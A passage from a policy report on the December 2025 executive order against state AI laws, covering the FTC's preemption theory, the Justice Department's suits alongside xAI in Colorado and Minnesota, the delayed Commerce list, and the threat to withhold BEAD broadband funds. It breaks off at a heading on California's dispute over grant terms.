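The change to the funding provision may matter less than it seems. Under the draft, a state could have become ineligible if the evaluation referred one of its laws to the task force. The final wording requires a finding that the law is onerous, but the order leaves that judgment to the Commerce Department. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025) described the provision as substantially unchanged.

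Gibson Dunn (2025) attributed the carve-outs to "intense pressure" from Republican-controlled states such as Florida. This is plausible, since Republican critics had raised child safety more often than any other issue. But the administration had considered child safety before the draft leaked. Trump said in his 18 November post that a federal standard could protect children.

### Who supported and opposed the order

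Sacks was the order's most prominent supporter within the administration, and technology trade groups quickly approved of it. Amy Bos of NetChoice said different state rules would create a "compliance nightmare" for AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025). INCOMPAS, which represents competitive telecom and technology companies, also welcomed the broadband condition because it had long wanted infrastructure spending and innovation policy to support each other.

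Andreessen Horowitz may have influenced the plan to sue states. Hendrix noted that Transformer's Shakeel Hashim had pointed out that the plan resembled a policy document from the firm. The resemblance does not show that the firm helped write the order, but the document shows that the order's main legal idea was already circulating in the industry.

Several Republican governors opposed the order, mostly because they thought states had to act while Congress did not. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida objected that Congress had offered no "coherent regulatory scheme" and had only tried to block states, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025). He was preparing an AI bill of rights for Florida that covered parental controls, data privacy and harms from data centers. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah preferred an executive order that would not bar state laws.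 "States must help protect children and families," he wrote in a post quoted by Michigan Public. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also disagreed with Trump about the order, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reported.

Republican attorneys general and state lawmakers were also against preemption, and warned that AI without restraints would cause serious harm, according to Pluribus News.

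Some of these critics were open to a national standard. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wanted to keep state laws at least until Congress adopted one, and thought Congress could borrow some of the states' ideas. DeSantis accepted that Congress could in theory preempt state laws. Hawley was less flexible about laws protecting children, and in October had called it "crazy" to override them. Republicans like Rounds thought the order had the sequence backward because it acted against state laws before any federal rules existed.

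Democrats objected more to the order's purpose and legality. E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI* quoted Governor Kathy Hochul of New York saying the White House was trying to "shield big corporations" and Governor Gavin Newsom of California calling the order a "con job". Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, called the funding threat "illegal federal coercion". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that preemption had stalled in Congress because it was "politically toxic", and predicted that an order bypassing Congress would face serious court challenges.

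### The signing

Trump signed the order in the Oval Office on 11 December, with Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick beside him. He said that either the United States or China would win the AI race, and that companies could not succeed if they needed approval from 50 states. "All you need is one hostile actor," he said, echoing his July warning about a "crazy governor".

Sacks said state legislatures had taken up more than 1,000 AI bills and passed more than 100 of them. He called for a single federal standard and said the administration's policy was to create one. Cruz compared the order to the "light touch" approach to the internet under President Bill Clinton, which he credited with helping the American economy outgrow the European Union's. The president adopted a version of the broadband condition in Cruz's moratorium five months after Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium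 from the budget bill.

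## What was the order's case against state AI laws?

In the order's first section, Trump made three complaints about state AI laws: that 50 sets of rules burden companies, that some laws force AI models to produce false results, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. The order's instructions to the FCC, the FTC and the Justice Department roughly match these complaints, though it doesn't formally pair each one with an agency. By December 2026, the FTC had proposed a policy statement and the Justice Department had weighed in on two lawsuits. The Commerce Department had missed its deadline for listing the state laws it considered onerous.

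### The cost of 50 sets of rules

Trump's first complaint was that state-by-state regulation creates a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". The order's text in the Federal Register gives no estimate of compliance costs.

The point about start-ups makes sense because much of the cost of following a law is fixed. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in annual revenue sells software that screens job applications, and spends $20,000 on lawyers and paperwork in each of ten states. That is 20% of its revenue. A competitor with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% on the same work.

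Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, and attorney general, Phil Weiser, both Democrats, shared this worry and had reservations about their own state's AI act, the most criticized of the state laws. They said a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation" made it harder to build a strong technology sector, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block.

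States have passed many AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. State regulation continued to expand after the order, during 2026, according to a report from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Jones (2026) announced the report on 1 December in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

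But the number of laws is a poor measure of the burden on any one company. A law on how state agencies use AI, or on AI-generated campaign ads, places no burden on a company that makes job-screening software. Some of the best-known laws also spare smaller companies their heaviest requirements. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Colorado's 2024 act exempted many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its most demanding paperwork.

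Supporters of a single standard can answer that exemptions also differ from state to state, so a small company still has to pay someone to work out which ones apply. State laws may also indirectly affect a start-up that builds its product on a large developer's model, by raising prices or delaying features.

The differences between the state laws matter more than their number. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning research group, compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most advanced models. All three states chose the same basic tools of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a developer might be able to use much of the same safety document in each.

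Similar laws can still create extra work. If one state requires a report on a safety incident within three days and another allows fifteen, a company can satisfy both by reporting within three. But if the states define an incident differently, the company has to assess every malfunction twice. Trump's complaint is plausible, but he offered no evidence of how large the problem is. It is probably smaller than "50 different regulatory regimes" suggests.

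Suing states would also be an odd way to give companies a single standard. If the Justice Department defeated Colorado's law in court, companies would still face the laws of California, New York and other states. They would have a single standard only if a federal rule replaced the state laws.

### The FCC's disclosure standard

The order comes closest to such a rule in section 6, under which the FCC is to consider a disclosure standard for AI models. Disclosure is a sensible place to start if the aim is to cut duplicate paperwork, because several states want companies to publish or report similar information.

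California's AB 2013, for example, requires generative AI companies to post a summary of their training data, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). An FCC standard might let a company file one federal disclosure instead of publishing the California summary.

The main objection is that the FCC may not have the power to do this. Congress gave the commission authority over communications by wire and radio. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets it preempt state rules that prevent a company from providing telecommunications service, but a company that trains a language model is not ordinarily providing that service. Its chatbot reaches customers over the internet, but banks also reach customers that way, and the FCC doesn't regulate what they disclose about their loans.

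The commission could reply that telecom companies use AI to manage their networks, so state AI rules might interfere with the services it does regulate. This is a reasonable argument for preempting a state rule that, say, stopped a phone company from using AI to route calls, but a weak one for a disclosure standard that covers every AI model.

The FCC also had no deadline while the Commerce Department held back its list, because the chairman's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes its findings. The order did not forbid the chairman from opening a proceeding earlier. But even an early start would not have produced a standard quickly, because the order only asks the FCC to determine whether to adopt one.

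### Colorado's law and "false results"

Second, Trump complained that state laws increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models". His only example was Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in May 2024. He wrote that its ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently.

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and education. Cooper and colleagues describe its main duties. Suppose a Denver bank bought an AI system to score mortgage applications:

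- The developer would have to disclose how it trained the system and what risks of discrimination might arise from its intended uses.
- The bank would have to run a risk management program, assess the system's impact, and tell applicants when the system was involved in a decision about them.
- Both would have to use reasonable care to protect applicants from algorithmic discrimination, which included discriminatory effects as well as deliberate discrimination.

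None of these duties specified what a model must output. Trump's concern was about the incentive the last one created, and it has some basis. If the mortgage system's scores are accurate, 90% of the applicants it rates as 90% likely to repay will do so. If one group has lower scores on average, the bank will approve a smaller share of its members. A developer worried about liability could raise that group's scores until the approval rates matched. A score of 90% might then mean an 85% chance of repayment for some applicants, and the bank would have less accurate information than before.

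However, the act did not require equal approval rates. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, but Trump left out the word "unlawful" when he quoted the definition in the order. Under civil rights law, a lender or employer can often justify a practice that affects groups differently by showing a legitimate business need for it. A bank with accurate scores might well have been able to show such a need.

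Correcting bias can also make a system more accurate. A hiring model trained on the past decisions of managers who undervalued women will learn to predict whom those managers liked rather than who would do the job well. Adjusting its scores for women would make them better predictions of job performance. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents low-income consumers, made a similar argument to the FTC. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate, and cites more than a decade of research on AI systems.

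Colorado's law might therefore have pushed some companies toward less accurate outputs and others toward more accurate ones. The act never took effect in its original form, so nobody could measure which effect would have been larger.

Colorado lawmakers had already postponed the act to 30 June 2026 after failing to agree on amendments. Between the end of April and the start of July, the state repealed it and replaced it with a revised law, SB 26-189. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, the revision made clear that existing federal and state civil rights laws would be the standard for judging bias in AI systems. This partly answers Trump's complaint, since a company would not have to meet a new standard of fairness written just for AI.

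Federal pressure probably made delay less attractive. The order singled out Colorado, and the Justice Department went to court against the act in April, weeks before it was due to take effect. But the order doesn't fully explain the change, because Polis and Weiser had criticized the act long before the order, and lawmakers had already been trying to amend it.

### The FTC's deception theory

Trump left it to the FTC to explain how federal law might override laws like Colorado's. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The commission answered with a nine-page proposal, which it published on 1 July 2026 after a 2–0 vote, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

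The argument has four steps, as the law firm Spencer Fane and others summarize it:

1. AI companies promise, directly or through their marketing, that their systems try to give the most accurate answer possible.
2. Consumers rely on that promise.
3. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal breaks the promise, which makes its conduct deceptive.
4. If a state law requires such steering, it conflicts with the FTC Act, and federal law prevails.

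The FTC's examples of steering include adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology, building in "equity" goals, and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that the FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limitations. A company could still get into trouble for misrepresenting how often its model hallucinates.

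The first three steps are a fairly normal use of the law. If a company advertised a chatbot as neutral but secretly instructed it to favor one political party, the FTC would have a good case that the advertisement was deceptive. The preemption claim depends on the last step, which is much weaker.

A company can avoid deceiving anyone by being open about what its model does, which weakens the claim that state AI laws conflict with the federal ban on deception. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" through truthful statements about its model's aims. A developer could therefore adjust its hiring software to comply with Colorado law, tell its customers so, and obey both laws.

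The FTC would reply that the disclosure must make clear that the company is putting other objectives ahead of what its customers asked for or would expect, and few companies would want to advertise that. But companies could still legally make the disclosure, however embarrassing. Colorado's original act also required disclosures about AI systems, so it is hard to see how the act forced anyone to keep the adjustments secret.

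The FTC could instead argue that state laws like Colorado's frustrate the purpose of the FTC Act, even if a company can obey both. That would also be a stretch, because the act doesn't expressly preempt state law and states have long enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside it. In February 2026, *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) predicted that the commission would try to preempt state laws despite having little authority to do so. Jung is a lawyer at TechFreedom, a technology policy group not known for favoring heavy regulation.

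Other critics relied on the First Amendment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the commission to withdraw the proposal because the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that applies economics to regulation, says it also submitted comments on constitutional limits.

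They are concerned that an official who calls a chatbot's answer ideological is judging an opinion. The FTC can check whether a chatbot gives the right date for a battle, but if a user asks whether a tax cut was fair, there is no accurate answer to compare the output with. The commission has a stronger case when a company has made a specific, false claim about its product than when it relies on what consumers supposedly expect from a chatbot whose maker never promised neutrality.

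Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compared the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television ads that promoted sugary foods to children. The Washington Post's editorial board said at the time that the plan would turn the FTC into a "great national nanny", and Congress responded by curbing the agency's powers.

News coverage differed on which Colorado law the FTC was targeting. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, a Stateline story (Sequeira, 2026), described the regulations at the center of the dispute as already repealed. That is true of the 2024 act, but the commission's text refers to Colorado's "recently revised" law. The FTC was therefore also objecting to the replacement, even though Colorado had tied it to existing civil rights laws. If the FTC is right about the new law, many older civil rights laws would seem to raise the same problem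 whenever a company uses AI to comply with them.

The proposal is a policy statement, so it would not cancel any state law even if the commission adopted it unchanged, but it could still influence companies. The agency said that complying with Colorado's law could itself violate the FTC Act, according to the Reuters report *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026). A company that adjusted its model to satisfy Colorado would have to consider the risk of a federal investigation, and might do less to comply.

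The official notice appeared on 7 July. The government's comment site had logged 40 comments by late July, according to the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). There was no sign of a final version by early December.

### Laws that reach beyond state borders

Trump's third complaint was that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders, impinging on interstate commerce". This argument is based on the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have long inferred from the clause that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

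AI companies have a plausible argument that a state regulating how a developer trains a model may change the product for everyone, as Trump warned in July 2025.

The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* in May 2023. California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small enclosures. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the ban mostly affected farms elsewhere. Pork producers argued that the law was unconstitutional because in practice it controlled farming outside California.

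All nine justices rejected a rule that would make a state law almost automatically invalid if it affected business in other states. Many ordinary state laws have such effects, and the Court's earlier cases had mostly involved states trying to favor their own companies. California's ban applied equally to pork from California and pork from Iowa.

The same reasoning would protect many AI laws. A state that requires every company selling a hiring tool to its residents to test the tool for bias treats a developer in Denver the same as one in San Francisco. The developer may find it cheaper to test the tool once and sell the same version everywhere, but the pork producers unsuccessfully raised the same objection.

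The decision left the Justice Department two arguments. It could argue that a state law directly regulates transactions with no real connection to the state, as a law would if it applied to a model whose developer neither worked in the state nor offered the model there. It could also use the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The justices disagreed about how to apply that test to the pork law, and four of them would have let the producers' suit continue.

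Balancing is probably the government's best argument against rules on training. A farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for the rest of the country, while training a separate frontier model for one state could be prohibitively expensive. But many rules don't require a separate model. Developers can change a chatbot's instructions or filters according to where the user is, and a law that only requires them to publish a document doesn't require any change to the model. The department would have to show that a particular law imposes a heavy burden, rather than complain generally about having to follow 50 states' rules.

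### The AI Litigation Task Force in court

The Justice Department's one-page memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) created the task force in January. Attorney General Pam Bondi or someone she chose would chair it, with the Associate Attorney General as vice chair. Other members would come from offices including the Civil Division and the Office of the Solicitor General, which represents the government in the Supreme Court.

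Under the order, the task force can challenge any state law inconsistent with the order's policy, "including, if appropriate", the laws that the Commerce Department identifies. Some lawyers expected the task force to wait for Commerce, but the order doesn't require this. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* described a process in which Commerce would first have to identify a state law and refer it. The Justice Department went to court while Commerce's list was still missing.

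Both of its known court filings against state AI laws by December 2026 were in lawsuits brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has sued at least three states.

| State law | What it does | When xAI sued | Justice Department's part | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Requires companies to post a summary of training data | December 2025 | None by late April 2026 | A judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and xAI appealed |
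| Colorado SB 24-205 | Requires reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | 9 April 2026 | Moved to join the suit on 24 April | Colorado replaced the law |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Bans tools that let users "nudify" images of people with AI | 27 July 2026 | Filed a statement of interest on 18 August | A judge refused to block the law in September, and the suit continued |

The Colorado case was the first in which the department intervened against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI had argued, among other things, that Colorado's act regulated companies outside the state and burdened interstate commerce. The department's complaint did not mention the act's effects on other states, as Cooper and colleagues pointed out, even though the order had listed interstate commerce first among the grounds for suing. Leaving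 that argument out was probably a sound choice after *Ross*.

The department relied instead on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in how AI affects people of different races and sexes. In its view, companies could do this only by discriminating on purpose. It also objected to the act's exemption for systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which it read as permission to discriminate.

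The objection to the diversity exemption is the stronger of the two, because the Supreme Court has become very skeptical of racial preferences and a state would need an excellent reason to allow them. The other objection would affect much more than AI. If preventing unintentional effects always amounted to unconstitutional discrimination, part of federal employment law would be in danger, because it has for decades made employers liable for some practices that unintentionally disadvantage a racial group.

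No court ruled on either argument in the first weeks. After the department intervened, xAI agreed to delay its request for an injunction until Weiser finished writing rules under the act, and the state agreed not to enforce the act against xAI in the meantime. Colorado then replaced the act, which removed the main target of the suit.

It is also unclear whether the task force was behind the Colorado filing. The department's press release did not mention the task force, and Axios got no immediate answer when it asked whether the suit was part of the work the order required. But the case closely matches the task force's assignment, since Colorado's act was the only state law the order named.

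The link to the order is clearer in Minnesota. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, whose office holds the vice chairmanship of the task force, signed the Justice Department's filing, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. The filing also invoked the December order, Raw Story reported in *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

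A statement of interest lets the government comment on a case without joining it. The department said it shared Minnesota's goal of fighting sexual abuse imagery and took no position on whether the judge should block the law. It argued that the law went further than the federal statutes. Federal law applies only to people who act knowingly, and it covers images of adults only when the adults have not consented. Minnesota's law has neither limit. The department said it could even apply to an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

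These are reasonable criticisms of how Minnesota drafted its law, and xAI made similar ones. But a state law isn't preempted just because it is stricter than a federal one. The department would still need to show that Congress meant to bar states from setting stricter rules, or that Minnesota's law violates the Constitution.

Minnesota was also a politically awkward place to defend the order. The legislature had passed its ban on AI nudification by a combined 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The state's lawyers cited the record of xAI's chatbot, Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children.

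Judge Donovan Frank declined in September to put the ban on hold. His ruling called it a law aimed at "undisputed harm", according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The state can seek fines of up to $500,000 per violation while the case continues. Frank did not settle whether the law is constitutional, and said the constitutional questions were complex. He based his decision partly on how long xAI had waited to sue, which suggested to him that the company did not face urgent harm.

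In November 2026, the Justice Department created another AI task force. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and to work with the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Policing AI misuse is different from challenging state laws, and the department may find some state laws useful for it.

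### The missing Commerce evaluation

The Commerce evaluation was supposed to turn Trump's general complaints into a list of specific laws. The list had to include at least those that require models to alter truthful outputs and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.

The Commerce Department did not publish the evaluation by the deadline of 11 March 2026. On 29 April, Cooper and colleagues wrote that the department had "yet to publicly release such a list", so accounts that say the evaluation came out in March are wrong.

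Its status after April is less certain, but it appears to have remained unpublished for at least several more months. When the FTC announced its proposal in July, it criticized Colorado's law and cited Trump's order but did not mention any Commerce finding against the law, though a published finding would have been an obvious thing to cite. This evidence is indirect, and Commerce may have finished the work without releasing it.

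The department faced hard choices in writing the list. California's AB 2013 seems like a natural candidate because it requires companies to disclose information about their training data. But Claims Journal reported that in March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to prove a violation of its free speech rights. Listing the law would have meant calling it constitutionally suspect soon after that ruling.

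The order makes no exception for laws that Republicans wrote, which created a different problem. The Commerce Department could have listed AI laws from Republican states such as Utah and Tennessee and angered the president's allies, or left them out and had to explain why similar laws in Democratic states were onerous.

The delay mattered most for the FCC's deadline and the broadband condition, which both depend on Commerce's findings. It also left legislatures that wanted to avoid trouble with no official list to check their laws against, though they could see that the administration disliked Colorado's law.

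## How was the threat to withhold broadband funds meant to work?

In the December order, Trump threatened to cut states off from about $21 billion in unspent broadband money if the Commerce Department found one of their AI laws onerous. Commerce would publish a list of such laws, and NTIA would issue a notice making the states on the list ineligible for the money. The threat did not cover the money for building broadband networks. No notice had appeared by early December 2026, almost nine months after it was due, but the threat had already led legislators in Louisiana to withdraw AI bills.

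### Where the $21 billion came from

NTIA announced in June 2023 how much of BEAD's $42.45 billion each of the 56 states and territories would get, according to a letter from Colorado's congressional delegation (2025). Texas got the most, $3.3 billion, and California came second, Broadband Breakfast reported. To use its allocation, a state had to hold a competition among internet providers and get NTIA's approval for a plan to pay the winners.

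The 2021 infrastructure law that created BEAD ranks the uses of the money. A bipartisan group of senators summarized the ranking in a December letter (Office of Senator Luján, 2025). States first connect places with no adequate service, then those with slow service, and then community institutions such as libraries. They may spend what remains on a wider range of "non-deployment" uses that serve the program's goals. Under the original rules, these included telehealth, cybersecurity, workforce development and digital literacy, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*.

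The money a state has left depends on its construction costs. On 6 June 2025, NTIA changed its rules to lower those costs, calling the changes the "Benefit of the Bargain" reforms. The new rules, in NTIA's *Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program*, required states to withdraw their provisional awards, hold at least one more round of bidding, and choose the combination of bids that cost the program least. They also ended the program's preference for fiber-optic cable, which let satellite and wireless companies compete on equal terms, and dropped labor, climate and other requirements from the Biden administration.

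Suppose a fiber company asked for $5,000 in federal money for each of 1,000 rural homes, and a satellite company asked for $1,500. The fiber company would normally have won under the old rules. Under the new ones, the state had to choose the satellite company if its service met the program's standards, which would save $3.5 million. The state could consider other qualities, such as network speed, only among bids within 15% of the lowest, so the fiber company would have had to bid $1,725 or less per home to have a chance.

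Something similar happened in Colorado. The state's first two rounds of bidding would have brought fiber to 70% of eligible locations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Colorado, Wyoming Clear NIST Approval on BEAD Plans*. After the state rebid the work under the new rules, fiber's share fell to nearly 48%, and satellite service took most of the rest.

NTIA also canceled its earlier approvals of non-deployment spending and said it would issue new guidance later. This left states with more unspent money and no approved way to spend it. Without the reforms, Trump would probably have had much less money to threaten to withhold from states six months later.

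*With all BEAD Plans Approved* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had approved every state and territory's plan by late August 2026, with a total of $18.19 billion for construction. NTIA still expected about $21 billion to be left over. The rest of the budget presumably covers administration and similar costs.

NTIA administrator Arielle Roth credited the reforms with saving the full $21 billion. Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* (2026) disputes that these are real savings, because the government may have to spend more later if satellite service proves too slow or unreliable.

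### How an AI law could cost a state its share

Section 5(a) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, requires NTIA's notice to exclude states with onerous AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", but how much exclusion federal law allows is disputed.

A state with one onerous law would lose its whole share, whether the law covered every AI developer or only the software that insurers use. The order provides no appeal process. It also doesn't specify whether a state could regain the money by repealing the law or promising not to enforce it, though NTIA could settle that in the notice.

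Commerce has to evaluate "existing" state laws, so a list published on time in March 2026 would not have included bills that legislatures passed later that spring. The delay broadened the threat, because a bill still under debate could become law before the list came out and be included.

A state on the list would keep the money for its approved construction plan because the order's ban covers only non-deployment funds. NTIA kept approving construction plans in states with prominent AI laws, including California, New York and Illinois.

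Some Democrats suspected that NTIA was treating California and Illinois differently. By the time of a House hearing on 30 June, they were the only two states without approval. Representative Nanette Barragán of California found this "a little hard to believe" because they were among the most Democratic states in the country. Roth denied that anyone had told her to slow California's application. Illinois became the last state to win approval in late August (Quinlan, 2026, *All states and territories secure approvals from NTIA on BEAD final proposals*).

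### What Colorado and California stood to lose

Colorado is a useful example because its 2024 AI act was the only state law Trump named in the order. The table uses figures from NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal Colorado Overview* (2026) and, for California, its *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026).

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | $826.5 million | $1,864.1 million |
| Construction plan | $420.6 million | $1,415.0 million |
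| Left over | $405.9 million | $449.1 million |
| Share left over | 49% | 24% |

If Commerce had listed Colorado's act, the state would still have had $420.6 million to connect about 96,000 homes, businesses and other locations. It would have lost access to the other $405.9 million, or slightly less if administrative costs come out of that sum. Colorado's members of Congress wanted to spend that money on more broadband infrastructure, including the lines that link local networks to the wider internet.

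Colorado has since replaced the act, so its share of the broadband funds would now depend on how Commerce judges the new law. The FTC objected to that law in July, which suggests that the state could still lose the money.

California's broadband allocation was more than twice Colorado's, but California stood to lose only about 11% more. The penalty depended on how much of its allocation a state had left after construction, not on how heavily its laws burdened AI companies.

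Missouri and Louisiana, both Republican-led, each had roughly twice as much at stake as Colorado or California. Missouri stood to lose $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026), and Louisiana about $800 million, according to The Center Square, a news service that covers state government.

### Other federal grants

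Section 5(b) could affect funding well beyond broadband because it requires every federal agency to review its discretionary grants and determine whether it may attach conditions about state AI laws. These grants could include a competitive grant for detecting wildfires, but they would not include highway money that Congress divides among the states by formula.

Suppose a state with a law on AI in hiring won a three-year, $5 million wildfire grant. Under the condition the order describes, the state would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce the hiring law for those three years. It could resume enforcement when the grant ended, unless it had won another grant with the same condition. A state that depends on a steady supply of federal grants might never enforce the law again.

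A state without such a law would have to avoid passing one. The order doesn't specify what would happen if a state took the money and passed an AI law a year later.

Section 5(b)'s conditions are less strict than the broadband penalty in one way, because a state could keep its law, suspend enforcement and still receive the money. Section 5(a), which contains the broadband penalty, doesn't mention that option. But section 5(b) covers more laws, because an agency could object to any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, including one that the Justice Department's task force has challenged, without waiting for Commerce's list.

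An agreement by state officials not to enforce a law might not fully suspend it either. Some state laws let private citizens sue companies, and the agreement would not necessarily stop those lawsuits.

The order doesn't require agencies to publish the results of their reviews, which makes it hard for a state to know whether an AI bill would put its other grants at risk.

### NTIA's missed deadlines

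States were already waiting for guidance on the leftover money when Trump signed the order. Roth said in October 2025 that the money "could be a powerful way to advance BEAD's goals", and in December she promised an update in early 2026, according to Fierce Network, a telecom news site. At first, NTIA only had to decide what states could spend the money on, but after the order it also had to decide which states to exclude.

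On 10 February 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that the money would go to the states and not back to the Treasury. The next day, NTIA held an online session to hear ideas for using it (NTIA, 2026).

Roth announced a delay on 6 March. In a statement quoted by Community Networks, she said NTIA was "taking additional time to review the comments". On 10 March, Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee complained in *E&C Democrats Press NTIA Administrator on BEAD Funding Updates* (2026) that NTIA had not answered their November letter. The order's deadline passed the next day without the general guidance or the AI notice.

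On 22 April, Lutnick said he hoped to finish the guidance "over the next two months", according to a letter from the Office of Representative McClain Delaney (2026). Two days later, Wisconsin's Democratic governor, Evers (2026), urged NTIA to release the state's share of more than $300 million "without delay". Lutnick's two months also passed without guidance.

At the House hearing on 30 June, Roth gave a new date of "this summer", as Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported. When Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, asked her about the AI condition, Roth said that AI and broadband had a "symbiotic relationship", but that there was "no final decision" on the notice and that it would comply with the law.

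The order left Roth little to decide. It requires a notice that excludes the listed states as far as federal law allows, so NTIA mainly had to determine what the law allows. Roth's answer suggests that the agency had not done so more than six months after Trump signed the order. NTIA also could not name the excluded states until Commerce had finished its list.

### The new construction round

NTIA finally issued a notice about the leftover money on 3 September, but it was about construction. States could use some of the money for another round of bidding to reach homes and businesses that the previous round had missed. Some had lost their expected service because a provider defaulted on another government program, and others were left out because a provider wrongly reported serving them.

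NTIA will cap each state's spending on the new round based on the number of newly eligible locations and the state's average cost per location, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Colorado's average is $4,378, so if it had 10,000 newly eligible locations, its cap would be about $44 million, or 11% of its leftover money.

NTIA postponed a decision on other uses to "subsequent guidance". Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, had asked for the construction round and welcomed it, but she still wanted states to be able to spend the money on uses such as precision agriculture (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). The day after the notice came out, the agency said more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

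The new round will reduce the $21 billion that Commerce could withhold, but probably by less than half. The Advanced Communications Law & Policy Institute at New York Law School initially estimated that $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion could be available for the round. It also estimated about $5.3 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations Remain, Researchers Say*. NTIA internally counted about 477,000 eligible locations, less than half the institute's count. Even the highest estimate would leave more than $11 billion that Commerce could withhold.

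It is unclear whether a state with an onerous AI law could take part in the new round. The order requires NTIA's notice to set conditions for the "remaining funding", but it excludes the listed states only from "non-deployment funds". People in the broadband debate often use "non-deployment funds" to mean all the leftover money. Under a literal reading, though, the phrase doesn't cover money that a state spends on construction, so the listed states could still join the round.

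Senators from both parties kept asking for the rest of the guidance. In late September, Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, led a letter to Lutnick and Roth. Four others signed it, including Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, according to Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

By 12 November, states had received lists of locations that might qualify for the new round. *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026) reported that states had about three months to handle challenges to the lists. They will then have 90 days for bidding, and NTIA will have another 90 to approve the results, so the process could last into the summer of 2027.

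### California's dispute over grant terms

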